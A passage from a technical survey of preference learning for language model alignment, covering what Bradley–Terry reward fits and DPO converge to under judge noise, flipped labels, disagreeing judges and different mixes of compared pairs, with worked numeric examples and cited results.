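A shared network complicates this because its parameters score every response, linked or not. Pukdee and colleagues define a *connectivity degree* that covers this case. For each pair of reward functions that the network can represent, they divide the functions' average squared disagreement about the compared gaps by their disagreement over the responses on which the developer will use the model. The connectivity degree is the smallest of these ratios. If the ratio is zero for some pair, the two functions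 fit unlimited data equally well but still disagree on the responses for which the model will be used. With a linear reward, this happens when some feature never differs between the two responses in a comparison. For example, if both responses in every comparison had the same length, no amount of data could determine the weight on length.

The last gap in the evidence is responses outside the support of μ, which judges never see. The population loss has no term for them, so their scores are extrapolations. In theory, the problem disappears when both responses come from the reference policy π_ref. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, points out that such pairs cover every response the KL-penalised optimum can produce, because that optimum puts no probability outside the support of π_ref.

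In practice, the reference policy can give some responses very little probability. Suppose a response has probability one in a million under π_ref and a reward 2 higher than all the others. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies its odds by e^20, about 485 million, and produces it 99.8% of the time. A million pairs drawn from the reference policy would contain it about twice. Unlimited data would determine its reward, but a dataset of any realistic size would include too few comparisons to estimate it well.

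### Noise sets the scale

In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 between two responses means that judges prefer the higher-reward one 73% of the time. The judges' inconsistency sets this scale. Suppose each response has a quality u(x, y), in whatever units the developer cares about, and a judge perceives this quality plus random noise and picks the response that seems better. Doubling every quality and all the noise would leave every choice the same, so the choices show only how large the quality gaps are relative to the noise.

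If T is the amount of noise in a judge's choices, the judge prefers a to b with probability σ((u(a) − u(b))/T). Kaufmann and colleagues simulated choices this way, with T = 0.2. The reward that satisfies the Bradley–Terry formula is then r* = u/T, so unlimited data recover u/T instead of u. The same difference in quality therefore produces a smaller gap in learned reward when judges are noisier.

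This changes what a given β does. The table takes two responses that are equally likely under π_ref and differ in quality by 1.

| Noise T | Judges prefer the better response | Learned gap | Best policy picks it at β = 0.5 | β needed for 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 2 | 98% | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 88% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.5 | 73% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 56% | 0.25 | 62% | 0.125 |

The best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(u/(Tβ)), so it depends on T and β only through their product. Doubling the labellers' noise T has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A β that worked with one group of labellers may keep the policy too close to the reference when the labellers are less consistent.

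Cleaning the labels instead widens the learned reward gaps. If three judges vote on each pair and the developer records the majority, a preference rate of 73% becomes 82%, and the learned gap grows from 1 to 1.53. Labels with no noise, such as those from a fixed scoring rule, push the gaps towards infinity.

Kallus avoids the problem by fixing a budget for the KL divergence instead of β. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant then leaves the policy unchanged, because the β that meets the budget changes by the same factor. In the table, a budget of 0.33 gives the 88% policy in every row. Normalising the rewards to a constant standard deviation, as Christiano and colleagues did, also removes the overall scale.

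Neither remedy helps if the noise varies from prompt to prompt. For example, judges may be more consistent about spelling than about medical advice. Within each prompt, the Bradley–Terry model still holds, with r* = u/T(x) generating the labels, and the fit recovers r* exactly. But the policy then improves its medical answers less than its spelling for the same difference in quality, and a single β or a single overall budget can't correct both. The true latent reward r* is therefore the wrong measure for a developer who cares about u.

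### The shape of the noise

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) connects the logistic curve σ to noise that follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve used to describe the largest of many random values. If the judge's impression of each response contains independent Gumbel noise, the difference between the two errors has a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula. If the noise is Gaussian instead, the difference is also Gaussian, which gives Thurstone's model, with the normal cumulative curve in place of σ. The function that turns a reward gap into a choice probability is called the *link function*.

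If the normal curve is stretched by a factor of 1.7, it never differs from the logistic curve by more than about one percentage point, but the two curves imply different reward gaps for very lopsided pairs. A preference rate of 75% corresponds to a gap of 1.10 on the logistic curve and 1.15 on the stretched normal curve, while a rate of 99.9% corresponds to gaps of 6.9 and 5.3.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give an exact test of whether the logistic curve is right. A predictor free to assign any number to each pair, rather than computing it from two scores, would minimise the population loss by assigning the pair's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Scores can reproduce these log-odds only if, for any three responses, the log-odds of a over b plus those of b over c equal those of a over c. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the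 rewards of a and b, and of b and c, are one standard deviation of the noise apart, so that a beats b and b beats c 84% of the time. Each of these pairs has log-odds of 1.67, so the log-odds of a over c would have to be 3.34, but a actually beats c 97.7% of the time, which gives log-odds of 3.76. Although a latent reward exists, no Bradley–Terry reward can match these choice probabilities exactly, however large the network.

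Kallus shows that unlimited data can determine the reward gaps up to a common scale even when the link is unknown, provided that there are at least three responses and enough variety among the pairs. If two reward functions explain the same choices through different increasing links, the gaps of one must be some increasing function m of the gaps of the other. For responses a, b and c, the gap between a and c is the sum of the gap between a and b and the gap between b and c. This holds under both rewards, so m(s + t) = m(s) + m(t), where s and t are the two smaller gaps under one of the rewards. The only increasing functions with this property multiply by a constant.

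To test the effect of assuming the wrong link, Kallus simulated choices among ten responses with the curve ½σ(4(Δr − s)) + ½σ(4(Δr + s)). At s = 0 it is logistic. At the largest shift, s = 1.5, judges prefer the better response only 56% of the time when the gap is 1, but 94% of the time when it is 2. A judge who adds a bonus of s to whichever response comes first would produce this curve if the order were random. With 1,000 pairs per run and a fixed KL budget, the average reward that DPO achieved fell as s grew. A method that estimates the curve from the data did best throughout. An experiment on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters gave similar results, but it had only four runs, and the methods that estimate the curve were less stable there. These curves are much further from logistic than the normal curve is, so the results are little evidence against using Bradley–Terry to approximate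 Thurstone's model.

### Flipped labels

Judges also make mistakes that have nothing to do with how close two responses are. They misread the instructions or click the wrong box. If a fraction ε of labels are reversed at random, the probability that the record shows a as the winner is

(1 − ε)σ(Δr) + ε(1 − σ(Δr)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δr).

This probability is at most 1 − ε, however large the gap. With ε = 0.1, even a perfect answer loses to gibberish in 10% of their comparisons.

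Random flips therefore differ from a general increase in noise. The table compares the log-odds under 10% flips with the log-odds from judges who never flip a label but are noisier overall. Setting T = 1.29 for these judges gives both the same effect on a gap of 1.

| True gap | Log-odds with 10% flips | Log-odds with noisier judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
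| 10 | 2.20 | 7.76 |

Noisier judges shrink every gap by the same factor, so the gaps still add up and a different β can compensate. Flips shrink large gaps much more than small ones. With flips, the log-odds for two gaps of 1 sum to 1.55, but the log-odds for a gap of 2 are 1.42, so the recorded choices fail Wills and colleagues' test for Bradley–Terry form.

The share of "wrong" labels is thus a poor guide to how much they distort the learned reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated Bradley–Terry judges chose the lower-reward response in 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons, yet the results still followed the scaling trend that the theory predicts, with a slightly looser fit. Those errors are concentrated in close pairs, and the reward model learns how close each pair is from how often they occur. Uniform random flips, even at less than a third of that rate,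 distort the reward recovered from unlimited data.

As long as ε is below one half, the response with the higher true reward still wins more than half the time. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses this fact with symmetric losses, for which ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) is a constant C. The expected loss with flips is then (1 − 2ε) times the clean loss plus εC, so flips don't change which reward function minimises it. The logistic loss isn't symmetric. If a symmetric loss such as σ(−d) is used instead, its expected value on a pair with p above one half keeps falling as the gap widens. Minimising it therefore recovers which response is better but not by how much, and J depends on both.

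If the flip rate ε is known, the developer can keep the logistic curve and model the flips by minimising −log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(d)). Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, because human error doesn't vanish even when the difference in reward is extreme. They assumed a 10% chance that a judge answers at random, which amounts to ε = 0.05 because half of random answers are right.

Label smoothing looks like a similar correction, but with unlimited data it makes the distortion worse. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the smoothed loss is only an upper bound on the exact one. When the labels already contain 10% flips, smoothing with ε = 0.1 in effect flips them a second time. A true gap of 1, which the flips had reduced to 0.78, falls to 0.61. An alternative called rDPO uses

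[−(1 − ε) log σ(d) + ε log σ(−d)]/(1 − 2ε),

whose average over flipped labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones, so its limit has the correct gaps if ε is right.

These corrections all work on the overall flip rate. Finding the individual flipped labels is much harder, because a surprising choice could be a flip or ordinary noise. Luo and colleagues calculate that if flipped and clean labels are equally common, even someone who knew r* would misclassify a label with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δr|), which is 27% for a reward gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Identifying every flip among n labels requires gaps of about log n, or 11.5 for 100,000 labels.

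Their own method weights each comparison, reducing or reversing the influence of labels that strongly contradict the fitted model. When they fine-tuned a language model on data with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, its win rate didn't fall as flips became more common, and was higher than that of ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. Repairing flips can't explain an advantage over clean labels. The method probably also discounts some genuine upsets, which carry the information about the size of the reward gaps. Their convergence proof covers the direction of a linear reward but not its scale.

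## What the fit converges to when no single latent reward explains the choices

The results for unlimited data assumed that a true latent reward r* generates the judges' choices. When no such reward exists, the fit still converges, but its limit depends on the mix of pairs the judges see, and changing that mix can reverse the ranking of two responses.

### The exact condition

Pukdee and colleagues give an exact condition for choice probabilities to have Bradley–Terry form. There must be a positive function h(x, y) such that, for every pair that judges compare,

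P(y beats y′ | x)/P(y′ beats y | x) = h(x, y)/h(x, y′).

The reward is then log h. The values of h cancel around any loop of comparisons, so the odds must multiply to 1. For three responses, this is equivalent to requiring that log-odds add up.

Comparisons that form no loops always satisfy the condition. If judges compare A with B and A with C but never B with C, the two score gaps can be set separately to match any two win rates. Most responses in language-model datasets appear in only one comparison, so those datasets contain almost no loops on which to check the condition directly.

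The condition holds if the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, with h equal to the density ratio p₊/p₋. It is no longer guaranteed if, for instance, a developer makes each rejected response by damaging the chosen one, because the two are then dependent. But the condition can also hold without independence. Pukdee and colleagues also prove that whenever choice probabilities have Bradley–Terry form, some process with independent draws would produce the same probabilities. One such process uses any p₋ and a p₊ proportional to e^r · p₋.

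*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson et al., 2023) treats h itself as a probability distribution. In its model, a judge has an implicit preference distribution p*(y) over responses and picks y over y′ with probability p*(y)/(p*(y) + p*(y′)). Fitting a reward model is then density estimation, because e^r converges to a multiple of p* as long as every pair has some chance of being sampled. Where both readings apply, p* is proportional to p₊/p₋, so it equals the distribution of chosen responses only if the rejected responses are uniformly distributed.

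The density reading suggests using p* directly as the policy, and the KL-penalised optimum is p* when β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform. However, a distribution that generates long sentences can imply a strong preference for short ones, depending on how judges are assumed to turn probabilities into choices. In the same paper, Dumoulin and colleagues trained a small language model on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as a simulated judge that chose between sentences according to their probabilities. It preferred sentences of 20 tokens or fewer to sentences of 30 or more 97% of the time, because every additional token lowers a sentence's probability. When they divided each log-probability by the sentence's length, the figure fell to 5%.

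### How the mix of pairs changes the ranking

Suppose judges compare three answers to one prompt. A is a poem, B is a prose explanation, and C is the same explanation with a mistake. A beats B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) because 60% of judges like the poem better. A also beats C 60% of the time, because most judges who want prose still choose it when it has a mistake. B beats C 90% of the time (odds of 9). A Bradley–Terry reward that matched A against B and B against C would give A odds of 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 over C, which is a win rate of 93% instead of the observed 60%.

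No reward can match all three win rates, so the fit can only approximate them, and errors on frequent pairs add more to the loss than errors on rare ones. The table shows what the fit converges to with unlimited labels for three different shares of B–C comparisons, with the rest split equally between A–B and A–C.

| Share of B–C pairs | Fitted: A beats B | Fitted: A beats C | Fitted: B beats C | Ranking |
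|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 46% | 74% | 76% | B, A, C |
| 20% | 50% | 70% | 70% | A and B tied, then C |
| 5% | 57% | 63% | 57% | A, B, C |

When all pairs are equally frequent, B ranks first because it has the most wins. If each pair is compared once, B wins 1.3 times on average, A 1.2 times and C 0.5 times. In this case, every fitted win rate is off by about 14 percentage points. When B–C pairs are rare, B's high win rate against C has little effect on the fit, and A ranks first.

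The policy amplifies this difference. With the same judge preferences, β = 0.1, and a reference policy that gives the three answers equal probability, the best policy for the first fit produces B 81% of the time, while the best policy for the last fit produces A 93% of the time.

### Weighting a pair is the same as sampling it more often

The population loss multiplies each pair's KL divergence by the pair's frequency. Doubling the weight on a pair's loss therefore has the same effect on the limit as showing the pair to judges twice as often. In the last row of the table, multiplying the loss on B–C pairs by 9.5 would restore the first row's limit and make B's reward the highest again.

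This equivalence has two limitations. A hundred labels with a weight of 9.5 have the same relative sampling error as a hundred ordinary labels, so weighting can't replace additional judgements. The equivalence also fails if the weight depends on which response won. If judges choose a 60% of the time, and a developer doubles the weight of the comparisons that a wins, the effective odds rise from 1.5 to 3 and the fit converges to 75%. Multiplying the loss by the strength of each preference can have this effect when the judges who prefer one response feel more strongly than those who prefer the other.

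If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the network can represent r*, weighting pairs without regard to which response won doesn't change the reward the fit converges to. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove the converse for DPO in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. They assume that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from one distribution μ and that the policy can give each response any probability. The DPO solution is then the same for every μ that gives all responses positive probability if and only if the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. This is because if μ puts nearly all its probability on two responses, the fit must match the judges' win rate for those two. If the solution never changes with μ, it must match the win rate for every other pair too, so a single reward explains all the choices.

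### When the network is the problem

The theorem doesn't cover networks that cannot represent the reward. For these, the limit can depend on the mix of pairs even when judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose that short, medium and long answers have true rewards of 0, 2 and 1, and that the reward model can only add a fixed amount w for each step up in length. If judges compare only short answers with medium ones, the fit gives w = 2. If they compare only medium with long, it gives w = −1, so the model penalises length. An equal mix gives w = 0.30.

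*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats both failures together: judges whose choices don't fit the assumed formula, and networks that can't represent r*. It splits the policy's expected shortfall in true reward into a part due to the limit, a part due to the variance of the estimate, and a smaller remainder. Its method uses a more flexible second preference model to reduce the variance. On Anthropic's "helpful" and "harmless" data, the method's responses won 77% to 81% of comparisons with those of baseline methods. But the part due to the limit is the same as for the ordinary fit, and reducing the variance can't remove it.

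### The fit orders responses by their average win rate

When both responses in a pair are independent draws from μ, a simple rule gives the fitted order. Setting the gradient of the population loss to zero gives, for each response i,

Σ_j μ_j P(i beats j) = Σ_j μ_j σ(r_i − r_j).

The left side is the response's average win rate against an opponent drawn from μ. This is also called its *Borda count*, after a voting rule that scores candidates by how many rivals they beat on each ballot. The right side increases with r_i, so responses with higher Borda counts must have higher fitted rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) states this result for DPO, adapting one by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell.

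In the example, A has a higher Borda count than B exactly when C makes up less than a quarter of the draws. A policy that learned to avoid mistakes would produce fewer answers like C. If the next pairs were drawn from its responses, A could overtake B even though the judges' preferences had not changed.

*Identity Preference Optimization* (IPO), a relative of DPO, uses the Borda count explicitly. It maximises the probability that a response from the policy beats one drawn from μ, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(Borda count/β), with the Borda count in place of the reward.

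Chen and colleagues ask whether IPO gives better responses more probability under a uniform reference policy. They first test whether it ranks a *Condorcet winner* first. This is a response that beats every other one more than half the time, as A does in the example. For every fixed μ, there are choice probabilities with a Condorcet winner that IPO does not rank first. But for any set of choice probabilities with such a winner, there is some μ under which IPO ranks it first. A μ that draws the winner almost every time is enough, because the winner then scores about 50%, mostly against itself, and every other response scores less. To choose such a μ, a developer would have to know the winner in advance or estimate it from earlier comparisons.

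A full ranking is harder to recover. Chen and colleagues construct preferences with a consistent order from best to worst for which the fitted reward can rank the best response anywhere except last, depending on μ. For some other preferences with a consistent order, no μ that covers every response recovers the whole ranking.

These reversals are impossible under *strong transitivity*, which requires that if i ranks above j and j above k, then i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well against every opponent, so its Borda count is at least as high under any μ. The poem violates strong transitivity because it beats C only 60% of the time, while B, which ranks below the poem, beats C 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies strong transitivity, and so does Thurstone's model with Gaussian noise. Since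 DPO also orders responses by their Borda counts, assuming a logistic curve when the noise is Gaussian changes only the gaps between responses, not their order, for any μ.

IPO's gaps depend on μ even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. If three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the Borda counts of the best two differ by 0.204 under uniform sampling. If μ draws the three with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the difference grows to 0.223, and the policy favours the best response more strongly. Chen and colleagues prove that shifting μ towards the better responses has this effect under conditions that include many Bradley–Terry preferences. DPO would recover a gap of 1 under either μ.

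### Judges who disagree

Judges' combined choices can violate the Bradley–Terry model even if each judge follows it. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size, each with its own rewards for three responses.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward in group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If the labels don't record who made them, the data contain the average of the two groups' choice probabilities: a beats b 49.8% of the time, b beats c 52.0% and a beats c 57.5%. No single reward fits these probabilities, because the first two log-odds would have to sum to the third, but they sum to 0.07 and the third is 0.30. This happens because σ is nearly flat for large gaps. Group 1 prefers a to b by 5 and group 2 prefers b to a by 6, but each group chooses its favourite of the two more than 99% of the time, so the labels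 barely show the difference in strength.

Response b has the highest average reward, but a has the highest Borda count under uniform sampling. The order of a and b also depends on how often c is drawn. If a and b are equally common, b ranks above a when c makes up 2% of draws and below a when c makes up 4%.

This kind of error can occur even when the choices pass the Bradley–Terry test. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries (with rewards of 0, 1 and 4 for short, medium and long), a third strongly prefer short ones (4, 1 and 0), and a third slightly prefer medium ones (0, 1 and 0). Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, 1 against 1.33 for each of the others. But they beat each of the others 50.3% of the time, while short and long ones beat each other equally often. These probabilities have exact Bradley–Terry form, with a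 reward 0.013 higher for medium. The fit would therefore predict every choice probability perfectly, and it would be the same whatever mix of pairs was compared. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the best policy for the fitted reward produces medium summaries 36% of the time, whereas the best policy for the average reward produces them less than 2% of the time.

Dumoulin and colleagues observed the same pull towards the middle in simulations. One simulated judge liked iced coffee and another liked hot coffee, and the data didn't record who made each choice. The model trained on their pooled choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee. When the researchers repeated the test with language models, using one judge that favoured short sentences and one that favoured long ones, the trained model produced many medium-length sentences. When a single judge liked both short and long sentences,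 the model correctly learned to produce both and avoid medium-length ones.

### What anonymous labels can't reveal

Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss function can recover the average reward from the same data. When there are at least two responses and at least two groups, anonymous comparisons don't determine which response has the higher average reward, whatever continuous formula describes the choices.

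In one population, everybody's reward is 0.41 higher for response a than for response b, so a wins 60% of comparisons. In another, 70% of people prefer a by 1.78 and 30% prefer b by 6. Response a still wins 60% of the time, but the average reward is 0.55 higher for b. If each person labels one pair anonymously, the two populations produce datasets with the same distribution, so no amount of this data can distinguish them.

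The variance of the reward gap across people, which measures most of the error from treating a mixed group as one judge, is just as hard to recover. Shirali and colleagues show that no estimator that minimises an average loss can learn this variance from anonymous labels. Knowing which labels came from the same person makes this possible, and they use such linked labels to derive an approximate correction to DPO. In a small simulation with three groups, the correction moved the policy towards the responses with the highest average reward.

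If every group labels every pair and the groups choose independently, the average reward can be recovered exactly. The odds that all groups pick a rather than all pick b are the product of the groups' separate odds, so the logarithm of those odds is the sum of the groups' reward gaps. Fitting the usual loss to only the unanimous pairs therefore recovers this sum, and dividing it by the number of groups gives the average gap. In the summaries example, the three groups agree on only 9% of short–medium pairs, but among those pairs the odds favour short summaries by e to 1, which gives the correct average gap of 1/3.

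Discarding 91% of the comparisons wastes a lot of data, but with more than three groups, every consistent loss of this kind has to ignore the pairs on which groups disagree. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each group and average their scores. This uses all the labels, but it requires knowing each judge's group and takes more training and storage.

### How much average utility the fit can lose

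*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a training method can lose in the worst case. Each person has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(κ(u(y) − u(y′))), where κ sets how sharply choices respond to utility. The paper writes κ as β, but it is unrelated to the KL weight. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio, with unlimited comparisons, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

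If each person labels a single pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(κ) = (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ))

when there are many responses. Suppose people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, so that κ is about 4.6. The bound is then 2.34. Gölz and colleagues prove it with a population much like the following. About 19% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The other 81% give the special response 0 and everything else 0.1. Every pair of responses then splits the judges evenly, so the labels contain no trace of the special response, although its average utility is about 2.3 times that of any other.

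Without a KL limit, RLHF chooses the response with the highest Borda count. Its distortion is at most D(κ)², which is 5.5 for κ = 4.6, and at least roughly κ when κ is large. Nash Learning from Human Feedback achieves a distortion of exactly D(κ). It searches for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit would beat in more than half of comparisons, and it does this without fitting a reward.

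The difference is much larger with a KL limit, where RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in κ. The example that shows this has three responses, a, b and c. For most people, their utilities are 1/κ, 0 and 1, while a tiny minority likes only b. Nearly all comparisons involving a or b are against c, which most people choose over both, so the minority's strong support can give b slightly more wins than a. The reference policy almost never produces c, so the KL limit effectively leaves only a and b, and RLHF chooses b. At κ = 4.6, a minority of just over 3% is enough for this to happen, and the average utility of a is about 6 times that of b. At κ = 10, the ratio is about 640.

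The bound can fail entirely if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that for any κ, some ways of pairing responses make RLHF's distortion arbitrarily large, while the guarantee for Nash learning still holds. They note that Chatbot Arena, which also fits a Bradley–Terry model, deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. But both bad cases for RLHF depend on an unfavourable choice of pairs. The exponential example needs a μ very different from the reference policy, and the paper leaves open how large the distortion can be when the pairs come from the reference policy itself.

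### Is one averaged reward enough?

One can still defend a single reward when people disagree by defining r* as the average of everyone's rewards. J is then well defined, and one policy still maximises it. Shirali and colleagues support this objective. Comparisons never determine the zero point of a group's rewards, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards should not change the combined ranking. Averaging satisfies this requirement, but taking the lowest reward across groups does not, because adding 10 to one group's rewards can leave the other group to decide every ranking alone. Shirali and colleagues show that, under weak assumptions, only weighted sums satisfy the requirement.

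The average still involves a value judgement about how much each person counts. A judge's noise level T sets the scale of their reward, so someone with T = 0.5 counts four times as much as someone with T = 2 who cares equally about the same difference in quality. Shirali and colleagues call how to combine people's rewards a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

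Even when r* is defined as the average, the ordinary fit may not recover it. The fit is close to the average when people disagree weakly, because σ is nearly straight for small gaps, and further off when they disagree strongly, because σ is flat for large ones. If half of the judges prefer a by 1 and the other half prefer b by 0.5, the average gap is 0.25 and the fitted gap is 0.22. If the gaps are six times as large, the average is 1.5 but the fitted gap is only 0.09. The distortion bounds follow the same pattern. At κ = 1, where people choose their favourite over their least favourite 73% of the time, RLHF without a KL limit loses at most about 15% of the best achievable average utility.

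In survey data, the mix of options seems to matter for a minority of questions. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, then varied how often each answer would appear as an opponent. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer for 136 (9%). For half of these 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the probability between answers was enough to change the ranking. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Under uniform sampling, the Borda count ranked the third of four options first, although no group ranked it higher than second, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. The Borda ranking was stable for the other 80% of questions, but it may still differ from the ranking by average reward, as the summaries example shows.

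Shirali and colleagues also tested the reply on a language model with 8 billion parameters. They relabelled Anthropic's "helpful" and "harmless" data with three simulated groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length text, and fine-tuned the model on the result. When a randomly chosen group labelled each training pair, the reward model ordered 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the average reward. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. Ignoring the disagreement therefore lowered agreement with the average reward by about 4 percentage points in each case, less than the error that remained with unanimous labels. This favours the single averaged reward, but the test checks only the order of each pair, not the size of the reward gap.

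## Choosing which pairs to label

When one latent reward explains the judges' choices and the network can represent it, the mix of pairs affects how many labels the fit needs to get close to its limit, but not the limit itself.

### How much one label reveals

Suppose that r* = r_θ for some true parameters θ*, and that a developer fits θ to n labelled pairs. For large n, the estimate is approximately normal around θ*, with covariance Σ⁻¹/n, where

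Σ = E[p(1 − p) · g gᵀ] and g = ∇_θ r*(x, a) − ∇_θ r*(x, b).

Here p = σ(Δr) is the probability that the judge picks a, so p(1 − p) is the variance of the label. The average is over the prompts and over the pairs that μ produces.

The formula follows from the gradient of one pair, which is (σ(d) − 1)g if a wins and σ(d)g if b wins. At θ* this gradient has mean zero and covariance p(1 − p)g gᵀ. Averaged over pairs, the covariance is Σ, which is also the curvature of the population loss at θ* because the derivative of σ(d) is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)). The error in the estimate is roughly the noise in the gradient divided by the curvature, so its covariance is Σ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹/n = Σ⁻¹/n. Feng and colleagues prove a more general version for any μ, which allows prompts to have different weights in the loss and bounds the covariance by a constant times Σ⁻¹/n.

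The label variance is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair, 0.20 for a reward gap of 1, 0.10 for a gap of 2 and 0.05 for a gap of 3. The matrix g gᵀ carries information only along the direction of g, and carries more when g is longer. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend pairs that are similar in quality but have very different gradients.

The two requirements often conflict, because two nearly identical responses have both a small reward gap and a small g. If the reward is a weight w times the number of correct facts, and the responses differ by δ facts, then the gap is wδ and the label's information about w is δ²p(1 − p). The label gives no information about w when δ = 0, and almost none when δ is very large, because the outcome is then nearly certain. The most informative pair has a gap of 2.4, at which judges choose the same response 92% of the time.

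The conflict eases when the reward depends on several features. A short answer with many correct facts and a long one with fewer may be equally good, which makes the label as uncertain as possible even though g is still large. Such a label helps show how judges weigh length against correctness.

Even so, a dataset of only perfectly matched pairs would be poor. If the reward is linear in θ, the gap is θ*·g, so a gap of zero means that g is perpendicular to θ*. Any multiple of θ*, even a negative one, would then predict 50% for every pair. A developer therefore needs some lopsided pairs to learn the scale.

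### Direct comparisons and chains

If each response has its own free score, g has the same length for every pair, and only the label variance and the pattern of comparisons matter. With unlimited data, some comparisons of the top two responses and some of the bottom two, in any proportion, were enough to estimate the gaps between three responses with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of the gap between the best and worst responses is 0.51 if 980 labels go to the top pair and 20 to the bottom pair, but only 0.14 if the labels are split equally.

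Comparing the best and worst responses directly 1,000 times does better still, with a standard error of 0.10, even though those labels are more predictable. Comparing each of them with a response halfway between is more efficient only when the total gap exceeds about 3.3, where judges pick the best over the worst a little over 96% of the time. For a gap of 6, the direct comparison needs 4.6 times as many labels for the same standard error.

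### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues study a different measure of success, the share of test pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as r*. An error in the estimated gap can reverse a pair only if it is at least as large as the true gap, which they call the *margin*. The size of the error depends on the connectivity degree λ, which measures how well the training pairs determine the rewards of the test responses in the worst case. They prove that for every threshold k > 0, with high probability,

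accuracy ≥ P(|Δr*| ≥ k) − D·C_n/(k²λ),

where D is a constant and C_n is a complexity term that shrinks as the number of labels grows. The first term counts the test pairs with a margin of at least k. The second bounds the share of pairs on which the estimation error exceeds k.

For free scores, λ is equivalent to the Fiedler value, a standard measure of graph connectivity that is small when only a few comparisons link two parts of the graph. For a linear reward, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of feature differences. This matrix resembles Σ without the label variance. The bound depends on the label variance only through its lowest possible value, which is σ(2B)σ(−2B) for rewards between −B and B. The greater label uncertainty of a close pair therefore does not improve the bound.

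To test the effect of margins, Pukdee and colleagues returned to their 16 artificial items and replaced each item's true score with its rank, evenly spaced between −1 and 1. This kept the order but widened the smallest gaps. Training on the new scores gave more accurate orderings, especially with few labels, and helped most on the pairs that had been closest in true score.

To test connectivity, they kept r* fixed and varied the distribution of rejected responses from very poor ones to very good ones. Both extremes lowered connectivity, and low connectivity went with low accuracy. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, which is expected because connectivity is a worst-case measure. They also multiplied all the true scores by different factors and chose the rejected responses to maximise connectivity. Choosing them this way improved accuracy when the scores were large, but when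 the scores were small, the gaps between them were too narrow for better connectivity to help.

The final experiment trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, one of the four. The true margins are unknown here, so the table gives the margins of the learned rewards.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
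|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margin but scored higher than the two safety-oriented datasets, which supports the claim that connectivity matters. However, HH-RLHF scored lower than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having almost four times the connectivity and a slightly larger margin. Comparing four datasets that also differ in subject and label quality can't separate the effects of these factors.

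### Why both results can be right

The finding that close pairs are informative is compatible with the finding that large margins help, because the two concern different quantities. Feng and colleagues' formula gives the error in the parameters for different choices of pairs shown to the judge, with r* fixed. Pukdee and colleagues' margin result describes how often a given amount of error reverses the order of a test pair as r* varies.

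Suppose a developer collects 100 labels on a pair with a gap of 0.2 and 100 on a pair with a gap of 2. The standard error of the estimated gap is 0.20 for the close pair and 0.31 for the wide one. The close pair's gap is estimated more precisely, but it is only about one standard error from zero, so the pair's order is still in doubt. The wide pair's gap is more than six standard errors from zero.

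A developer usually can't change the margin by which one response is better than another. But the developer can affect margins when the method of building the dataset changes the reward that the fit converges to, as best-of-N sampling does.

### What best-of-N data teach

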